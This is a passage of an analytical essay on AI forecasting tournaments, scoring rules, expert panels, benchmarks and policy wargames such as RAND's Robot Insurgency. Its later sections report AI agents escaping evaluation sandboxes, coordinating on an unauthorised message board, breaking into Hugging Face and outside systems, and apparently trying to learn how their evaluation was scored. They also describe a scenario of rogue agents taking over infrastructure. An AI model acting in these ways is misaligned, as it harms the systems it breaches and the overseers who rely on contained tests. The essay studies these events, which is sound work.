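She also thinks it is useful to watch how a forecast changes. In December 2021, when newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34 per cent. They raised it to 45 per cent by late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting, but it doesn't answer the objection about reference classes, because there have been many earlier wars to compare with. Her indirect answer is that people who keep getting the pace of AI progress right probably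 understand what drives it, and that this should earn them some trust on the larger questions. Researchers have since checked part of this claim.

### The persuasion tournament and its results

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and later joined mixed groups before forecasting again. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Because no one could collect a reward after human extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on long-run questions for predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants typically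 spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

The tournament changed few minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them said 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter said 12 per cent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the best exercise of its kind, and use the spread as evidence that the numbers mostly measure how worried each group is. In a follow-up, the organisers brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, and much of the gap came from broad differences in worldview.

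The short-run questions have been more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of the 38 concerned AI. Three were about how well language models would do on standard tests, and one was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

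| AI question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were less accurate. The four questions aren't independent, because a person who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them. But an earlier contest had the same result. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of test scores between 2021 and 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that experts and superforecasters both guessed too low on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers had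 corrected themselves, while the superforecasters still guessed too low.

Outside AI, the experts had no such advantage. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to forecast without human forecasters.

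Forecasting Research Institute staff also found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views of the long-run risks. So there is no evidence yet that short-run accuracy can help identify whose forecasts about extinction to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who insisted on using the estimates should prefer those of the superforecasters, but the superforecasters later turned out to be the worse of the two groups at predicting AI.

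### How long it takes to expose an exaggerated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record could not reveal who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, so G reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 per cent chance of the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened.

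These numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events. One of them may get easier questions, and that luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1 per cent, which changes the calculation a great deal.

Write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and p for the true probability. When p is below ε, F's expected lead on the logarithmic score is

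p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

Adding this up over all values of p from 0 to ε gives an average lead of about ε²/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per forecast. The variance of the lead is also about ε²/4. For us to be 95 per cent sure that F is ahead, the average lead has to be 1.645 times its standard error, which requires about 1.645² × 4/ε² forecasts, or roughly 110,000. The same calculation with the Brier score gives about 80,000.

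Out of 100,000 forecasts, only about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and about five of those events occur. F gains slightly on each one that doesn't occur and loses much more on each one that does, so just a couple more occurring than expected can eliminate F's lead.

A hundred thousand questions is a thousandth of the lower of the two published figures, but it is still impractical. FRI's tournament had 172 questions, and only 38 of them had answers three years later. An organiser who asked only about rare events would need about 1,000. Large overestimates can be detected with even fewer. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, a result that would be only 5 per cent likely if the person were right. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of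 error "simply empirically undetectable". But the 300 events would have to be something like dam failures, and accuracy about dams is little evidence of accuracy about superintelligence, because superintelligence still lacks a reference class.

They also suspect that the published risks are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to round up. Both effects could plausibly inflate estimates of extinction risk. On resolved questions about AI progress, however, most forecasters underestimated it.

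### Predicting the winner without the moves

Some people think a general argument can support a forecast when past cases can't. One reader of AI as Normal Technology wrote that he could confidently predict losing to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play as well as Deep Blue. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this argument for years. He connects it with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who said that he could not write realistic characters much cleverer than himself.

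The chess rating system makes the point exact. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With equal ratings the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics. So when a sceptic demands to know exactly how a superintelligence would defeat a government, and concludes from the lack of an answer that it couldn't, the sceptic is asking for more than anyone needs to predict a chess result.

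The argument is limited, though, because not every game lets the stronger player win as chess does. In noughts and crosses, a child who knows the game can force a draw against any opponent, and in roulette, intelligence gives no advantage. Even in chess, the formula assumes that both sides start with the same pieces, and a 400-point lead may not be enough for a player who starts without a queen. Ratings are also calculated from many games between real players, and no such record exists for contests between an AI and a state.

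Someone who uses the argument about AI therefore has to say what the contest is and what each side starts with. Skill can win when the contest is breaking into computer networks, as AISI's tests have shown. Making a new weapon without a laboratory might be more like noughts and crosses, where extra skill soon stops helping. The claim then becomes conditional, like those discussed earlier, and supporting it requires evidence about laboratories or networks as well as about intelligence.

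### A forecast of 2026 from 2021

If AI progress were as unpredictable as the strongest form of the objection implies, a detailed forecast made five years ahead should be badly wrong by now. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, published such a forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He said that he had to make a lot up and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. Although it was a scenario, he built it from his best guesses, so it is fair to score them.

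Kokotajlo predicted that excitement about chatbots would become "insane" in 2023. By 2025, he thought, developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run for longer, write notes to themselves and work in groups, which he called bureaucracies. This is close to what people now call reasoning models and agents. He expected useful AI assistants in 2026, with no visible effect on economic growth. In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he explains that he mostly asked what the obvious next step would be and extended published trends in model size, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

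Some of Kokotajlo's dates were far off. *Introducing AI 2027*, from Astral Codex Ten, points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as he had predicted. AI also reached human level at the board game Diplomacy about three years before he expected. He thought that agents would come from training language models on games, but developers trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. He expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, and they didn't. His worst miss was about society, where he imagined AI propaganda splitting the internet into separate territories by 2026, including one run by a coalition of Christians with its own email and payment systems.

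*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) judged 19 of the scenario's 35 claims about its first three years entirely correct. The share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The evaluation took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but one would expect accuracy to fall steadily for later years, as it did here.

Selection is also a problem, since many people made predictions about AI in 2021 and this one is famous because it did well. Kokotajlo anticipated the complaint and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed forecast from the same year that turned out better. That is a fair challenge to a rival forecaster, but it doesn't show how much of his success was luck. The pattern of his hits and misses is more useful. He predicted what the models would be able to do better than he predicted what governments,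 chip makers and churches would do with them.

### Panels of experts

A panel that forecasts every month avoids the selection problem, since its organisers publish the failures too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by FRI with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Tetlock and Narayanan are both co-authors. Narayanan's involvement is consistent with his 2024 essay, in which he objects to using probabilities of extinction in policy but accepts forecasts of ordinary AI milestones, because those events are common enough to measure forecasters' skill.

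The panel's short-run forecasts were soon out of date. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed. That was years earlier than the experts expected, but the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent meant solving five, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

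Something similar happened with METR's time horizons in the spring of 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast rose from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

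Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers from December 2024. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Todd writes that an AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

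Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work almost everywhere else keep failing there. Todd, a panel member whose forecasts were also too low, explains that progress sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend did last, and he says his forecasts improved once he stopped averaging the two. He also finds that the leaders of AI companies, whom many people accuse of hype, were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months.

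Forecasters who keep erring in the same direction can correct for it, as the machine learning researchers did in Steinhardt's contest. But a scenario author who relied on the panel's median in 2025 would have made the imagined AI too weak, whereas critics usually worry that scenarios make it too capable.

### The Remote Labor Index

Most of these tests have tidy problems with known answers. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure something closer to paid work. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. An AI agent receives the brief and must deliver the finished product. Three people then compare the result with a human professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority judges the AI's version at least as good. Scale Labs reports 94.4 per cent agreement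 among the raters.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. The leading score later rose to 4.17 per cent, and in July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave that result as 16.1 per cent when it came out. Some of the improvement by July came from better software around the models, which helps them use tools and keep track of long projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. It put two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21 per cent, so the top score is not typical of leading models.

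In July, a forecast of the November figure would have depended on how the forecaster extended the trend. The best score had doubled about every three months since October, and continuing that pace for four more months would have given a forecast of nearly 40 per cent. The score had also risen by about 1.7 percentage points a month, which would have given about 22 per cent. Both are reasonable ways to extend a trend, and the choice between them looks easy only in hindsight. Even the doubling has to slow down soon, because at that pace the score would pass 100 per cent about four months after November, but the series doesn't show when it will slow.

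### Test scores and what a system can do in the world

Even a perfect forecast of the index would not settle what the score means for an employer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on tests like this to go with real usefulness, but note that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Most jobs include finding out what the client wants, chasing colleagues for information and dealing with the consequences when something goes wrong, so a high score would not mean that an AI could do the whole job.

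The gap is wider for other tests. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which is a narrower standard than AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because a model can pass an exam without being able to replace anyone at work. Naam's comparison of benchmark scores with the companies' own work, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

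Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of them fairly junior and convinced that AI would advance fast. They forecast both test results and some effects outside the laboratory, which allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of question.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
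| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technological change as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, apart from the one for hacking, and they weren't all too low. The forecasts of revenue were out by a factor of about two, and those of public concern by a factor of about three in the opposite direction. The group also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Epoch AI suggests that people had worse data on effects in the world than on test scores, and recommends collecting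 more. That would help with revenue, which companies can count, but it is harder to see what data would have helped anyone predict how worried Americans would be.

Good forecasts of test scores also don't settle who is right about AGI. In the same survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate. Someone can predict every score correctly and still think that the tests have little to do with running a company. This may partly explain why the median expert on FRI's panel expected a model to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2030 but put AGI in 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, the system has to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of a person, and a majority of the panel has to agree that it exists. The 2050 date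 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely.

Ministries usually want to know what would happen if they acted, which is harder still to forecast. Alexander reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. When FRI tested such systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, they did much worse. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. For example, countries that build registers of data centres might suffer more AI incidents than others only because they have more data centres. To separate cause from correlation, FRI's researchers are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Real decisions can't be rerun this way, and it isn't clear how far skill at the game will carry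 over to real countries.

Forecasts are still useful to someone designing an exercise set a year ahead. They give a range for next year's scores in hacking or programming, and their track record suggests taking the upper part of that range seriously. The designer then has to work out what a system with that score could do at a tax office or a power company, with help from people who know the place.

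## The case for scenarios and games as preparation

Scenario planners and game designers can accept most of the critics' objection and still defend their work. An exercise can be useful even if the AI in it is unlikely, as long as the players notice something about their own organisation that they had missed. A power company that rehearses an attack by an AI agent may discover that it keeps its emergency telephone numbers on the network the agent has just taken over. This flaw is real whether or not such an agent ever exists, and the company can check it the same afternoon. Players may also find that two departments each expect the other to order a shutdown, or that nobody has asked whether the law allows one.

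This defence works because designers make up the AI but not the players, or the laws, telephone lists and rivalries the players bring with them. Its weakness is that every organisation has more gaps than it has the resources to fill, and the choice of imaginary AI affects which gaps the players find.

### From Herman Kahn to Shell

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND who studied nuclear war, helped pioneer scenario analysis in the 1960s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell adapted his approach. Before the oil shock of 1973, its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described futures in which the oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) repeats the usual account that Shell came through the shock much better than its rivals because of its scenarios, and that its example made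 the technique popular in business.

The evidence for this account is thin. Business readers learned the story largely from two articles that Wack published in 1985, twelve years after the event, about work he had run himself. Shell is also only one company, so we can't tell whether it did well because of its scenarios, its mix of oilfields and customers, or luck. Companies that wrote scenarios and then did badly had little reason to publicise them.

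Shell's managers knew that the producing countries could cut supply, but not whether they would. So even if the scenarios did help, the Shell story is better support for rehearsing something people already know to be possible than for rehearsing a capability that planners have to invent.

### What a game can teach

Smith and colleagues justify their use of games with a 1996 book chapter by Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, which they cite for the idea that a game can help people explore how the parts of a problem are related when nobody yet understands those relationships. Parson's working paper *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996) explains why this might be so.

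Parson lists eight things that officials may need to know about a problem such as climate change. A computer model can help with some of them, such as what a given cut in emissions would do. But it can't help decide which questions to ask, because its builders must choose them before they start. Models are also poor at handling what he calls strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about how other powerful parties will react. For instance, an American government considering a carbon tax has to guess how the oil-exporting countries would respond. A panel of experts could discuss that guess, but panels that report to many governments tend to avoid guesses that would offend one of them.

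In a game, people can try a decision and see how others react. Because the teams decide separately, the result can surprise even the designers. Players from different professions also know different facts. Parson repeats the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a game in which the Soviet Union invaded northern Iran. One military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as people had thought, because its residents cooked with kerosene. In a 1990 simulation of a planned reform of Britain's National Health Service, the new bodies that bought health care came under budget pressure and pushed hospitals to lower their quality. The reformers had not anticipated that everyone would need to agree on measures of quality first.

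The game led the planner to think of kerosene in Tehran. It didn't establish that any was there, but anyone could then have checked. The health service example is harder to check, because real purchasers might have behaved better than the players did. But the reformers could at least see that their plan contained no agreed measures of quality.

Parson says games can't predict events or test hypotheses. Each game is a single sample of something very complicated, and players tend to trust its lessons too much because the experience is vivid. Games can also be rigged, and before the Battle of Midway, rigged Japanese war games misled senior commanders into approving the operation. Parson's main safeguard is a long debriefing in which players criticise the exercise itself.

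According to *Parson: What Can You Learn from a Game?* (2007), a blog post that summarises the book chapter, Parson also doubted that games are a good way to teach decision-makers what a complex problem is like. For that to work, the designers must have built into the game something true and important that they understand at least as well as the players do. He saw more promise in games that give players the standing to tell the designers they are wrong. By this standard, an exercise meant to persuade officials that AI is dangerous is harder to justify than one meant to find out what they would do.

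Parson tried the method in July 1995. *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* describes how 25 people in four teams, representing the European Union, Russia, China and the United States, simulated negotiations over emissions set in 2005 and then in 2020. The goals explicitly excluded predicting the future. In the scenario, American interest in the climate collapsed in 1997 under a new administration, but President Clinton stayed in office until 2001. The scenario also included a treaty signed at Kyoto in 1997 that set distant targets and provided no means of meeting them. Critics said similar things about the real Kyoto treaty. The scenario's accuracy didn't matter much, because the exercise was about how governments define and enforce promises to each other.

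Parson also kept technological breakthroughs out of the scenario so that the climate problem would stay difficult. In several earlier exercises, people had invented breakthroughs that made the problem disappear. He complains that this lets players avoid the hard choices, and calls such inventions "major discontinuous events about whose origins and causation essentially nothing is known". An AI exercise can't follow his rule, because its subject is a technological breakthrough. His account suggests that AI games may reveal something about governments and companies, but it doesn't support the games' assumptions about the AI.

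### RAND's Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency, a scenario in the Day After AGI series, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix varied considerably between groups. The third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior, and the fourth had only officials.

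Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefed them, the players discussed options that their imaginary staff had prepared and then had to recommend a course of action to the President.

In the first of two turns, the players learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack with nobody controlling them. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and had started to take over factories, and their motives were unknown.

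In the first turn of every run, players argued about who was to blame, especially whether it was China. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to act before China could move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI had acted alone, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The players recognised that a government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its cooperation in the same week.

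They therefore looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps worth taking whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. "No-regret" slightly overstates the case, since isolating a data centre could cut off hospitals and banks that depend on it. The term also covers only uncertainty about who was responsible. All four groups faced an AI with essentially the same powers, so the exercise doesn't show whether these steps would be worth taking against a much weaker or stronger one.

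In the second turn, players in all four groups wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. The two groups that discussed the public disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy robots that might be dangerous, because some players feared that people would wreck machines needed for the recovery.

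The players also asked for a long list of things they thought the government lacked, including:

- a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, probably with help from AI companies;
- a way to shut down particular robots and control systems without shutting down all of them;
- backups for finance, food supply and health care;
- communications that the AI could not have compromised;
- a private channel to China for discussing an AI that nobody controls.

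One of the more convincing findings is that players who wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure did not know which infrastructure that was, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. This is evidence about the players, whether or not the imaginary AI was realistic. But someone else in government may have a better list. RAND's list of needs also partly reflects its note-takers' judgement, because they recorded needs they thought the discussion implied as well as those players stated.

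### A world that stays the same

RAND's instruction to assume an unchanged world makes sense if the aim is to find out what a government lacks today, because players must face the crisis with its current resources. But the exercise is a poor guide to how much damage such an attack would do. In every run, at least some players asked for AI tools to defend against AI attacks.

Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly, or in which the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. Comparing these with the first four would show how much of the disaster came from the world being unprepared and how much from the AI. The comparison would be rough unless RAND ran each version many times, because a different group of players could also change the result.

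### The incidents of 2026

The scenario placed its attack in late 2025 or early 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

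RAND's players anticipated some of the questions these incidents raised. They wanted to know whether an attack was deliberate and what the AI was trying to achieve. In the Hugging Face case, METR had to investigate the agents' motives and concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The players also expected the government to need outside experts to analyse an AI, and the published analyses of these cases came from a nonprofit and an AI company. Finally, the players wanted a quick way to shut systems down. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

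These matches are not strong evidence that the exercise worked. After almost any serious break-in, people want to know who did it, why, and how to stop it, and a security specialist could have listed those needs without playing a game.

The exercise's omissions are more informative. In the real cases, the agents came from American companies' own tests. The urgent problems were how to keep a test isolated, how to notice when agents start working together, and who is responsible when a test goes wrong. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November. RAND's published list of needs includes shutdown switches for robots and a private channel to China, but doesn't cover how AI companies should contain their own tests. The designers started the story after the agents had escaped and had the players advise a president. A first turn set inside an AI company a week before the attack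 might have led the players to ask how the agents got out.

The scale was also very different, since the real agents broke into companies' systems but did not take over the world's factories. So the incidents don't confirm the capability the scenario assumes, although they show that AI agents can enter outside systems without anyone intending it.

### Intelligence Rising

Robot Insurgency gave every group the same AI, but players in Intelligence Rising develop the AI themselves. Researchers based mainly in Cambridge and Oxford have developed the game since 2018. Its four teams usually represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two political actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the other teams have chosen.

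Research in the game follows a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which teams assigned units of AI talent to projects and rolled one die per unit to determine whether each project succeeded. The designers therefore decide which capabilities are possible, while the players' choices and the dice rolls determine which of them arrive and when. A facilitator then works out how they affect the world. Giving players this much control makes the game less predictable, but a team can develop an AI that works in a way the designers did not think of only if the facilitator allows it.

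Gruetzemacher and colleagues report what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours. One of the most common events was the theft of a rival's AI model or research secrets. The victims often didn't find out until late in the game, when they learned that their earlier success might have been for nothing. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Games also often ended better when players agreed to pause development before AGI, though the facilitators concede that this may be less realistic. Almost every game had at least one team that championed AI safety, but this did not guarantee a good ending.

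Some of these patterns may reflect the game's design more than anything about AI. People who believe a race to build AI will end badly are likely to design a game in which it does, and they also judge what happens when players race. The thefts are a little more informative, because players chose to commit them. But the game gives each team a score for "cyber power", which is a strong hint that they should use it.

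The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, because they wanted players to consider that progress might be faster than they thought. The faster pace also kept the politics familiar, since nobody knows how to play the American president of 2070. The facilitators report that, to their "chagrin", this pace turned out closer to reality than their original estimates. They are judging their own game, but their report fits the record of forecasters, who also underestimated the pace of progress. A designer who exaggerates to make a game more exciting may therefore end up closer to the truth than one who sticks to the best estimate. Here that was luck, because the designers had not chosen the faster pace for its accuracy.

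They were less successful at predicting who would build the AI. The game focuses on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but the authors admit that start-ups later produced the most innovative systems. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was also weaker on organisations than on models.

The paper lists several other limits. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, supplied the observations and co-wrote the paper, and they are similar in age, gender and academic background. Most players were young, well educated, fairly wealthy and from Europe or North America. They were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and it wasn't clear that the confident players were more accurate. The list of games shows how different the players were from the people they represented. Of the 43 games, 13 were for university courses or student groups and four were for AI companies,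 and the list doesn't name a government as the client for any of them.

The facilitators also say that playing can greatly change people's beliefs about AI. This is their impression from talking to players during and just after the games, and they say a separate study will measure the effect with surveys and interviews. Parson's doubts about games as a teaching method apply here, because one of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Controlled studies of role-play are a better test of whether players' judgement improves.

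### A game with no predictive power

In *Wargaming AGI development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Blough (2022) suggested adapting military wargames to explore how AGI might arrive. People who argue about AGI often ask each other for concrete examples, and he thought a game could supply them.

One of the games he admired was about the Peloponnesian War. Four of the five student teams playing Athens attacked Syracuse, even though they knew that the real attack had ended in disaster. They explained that Persia threatened Athens' wheat supply from the Black Sea and that there was plenty of wheat near Syracuse. The students had discovered why a terrible decision might once have looked sensible. But they could rely on historians for the facts about wheat and ships, whereas the designer of an AGI game would have to make up the equivalent facts.

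In a game about the future that Blough describes, the most expensive decision may have depended on a number that someone made up. Student teams representing countries at war each had $200 billion to spend on about 75 items, from aircraft carriers to quantum computers, although Russia and China had to share their budget. The American team spent a huge amount on a failed attempt to lead in quantum computing, because the game offered large rewards for success. When a reader of Blough's post asked why the rewards were so large, since the known uses of quantum computers did not seem to justify them, Blough said he didn't know. He guessed that the designers had assigned some advantages, such as a 25 per cent better chance of breaking into a rival's communications, and said that designers of an AGI game should vary assumptions like this one.

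Another reader of *Wargaming AGI Development* doubted that such games would be useful "because of how speculative it is". This reader thought military games were better grounded, and that running many scenarios under different assumptions might help, though designing them well would be incredibly hard. Blough largely agreed. He said a military game can have some predictive power when it is based on a good model of war, but that nobody has a good model of AGI, so an AGI game "wouldn't have any predictive power, at this stage".

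Blough still thought the games would be worthwhile. Players who have been through the same events can refer to them without first explaining their assumptions, which should make arguments faster and clearer. A game can also show several factors affecting each other at once, while most written debates take them one at a time. These benefits are modest and plausible, but Blough offers no evidence that people who have played such a game argue better than people who have spent the same two hours talking.

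### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has proposed using scenarios to test policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a proposal write a plausible story in which somebody adopts it and it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether every country, company and official in the story is doing what best serves its interests. If the writer can't produce such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw, though a proposal that passes this test may still be a bad one.

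The method can expose proposals that sound good but have little content. Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI" has to say which countries would do what. Someone who wants the United States to beat China to AGI has to explain what it would do with a one-year lead. It might sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up, and these choices would lead to very different worlds.

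The AI Futures Project also found a mistake in its own plan by writing a scenario. In the story, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could program better than any human. While writing it, the team realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The team therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and this changed what they thought governments should do now.

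This lesson does not depend much on how capable the AI is. Rivals who don't trust each other need some way to check an agreement, whether the AI they are worried about is slightly or vastly better than today's. Capability matters much more in another of the group's examples, which is about how laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause would help in the world of AI 2027. In that scenario, a company isn't sure it can trust an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Such laws would do little at that point. But if the main danger is criminals misusing a weaker AI, the courts will still be working, and the prospect of paying damages may make companies more careful. The group acknowledges this, so the example shows that people who disagree about liability may be imagining different AIs.

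One reader objected to the assumption that countries follow their interests, citing American tariffs as a policy driven by whim. A footnote already allowed for such behaviour, provided the scenario's writer explained it. In practice this gives the writer a lot of freedom, because a scenario can reach almost any ending if enough leaders act on impulse.

The authors also warn that writing out a story can make people more confident without making them less confused, and that readers and writers may fixate on one future. They recommend looking for policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. Formal methods of robust planning try to do this systematically.

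### Which lessons survive a different AI

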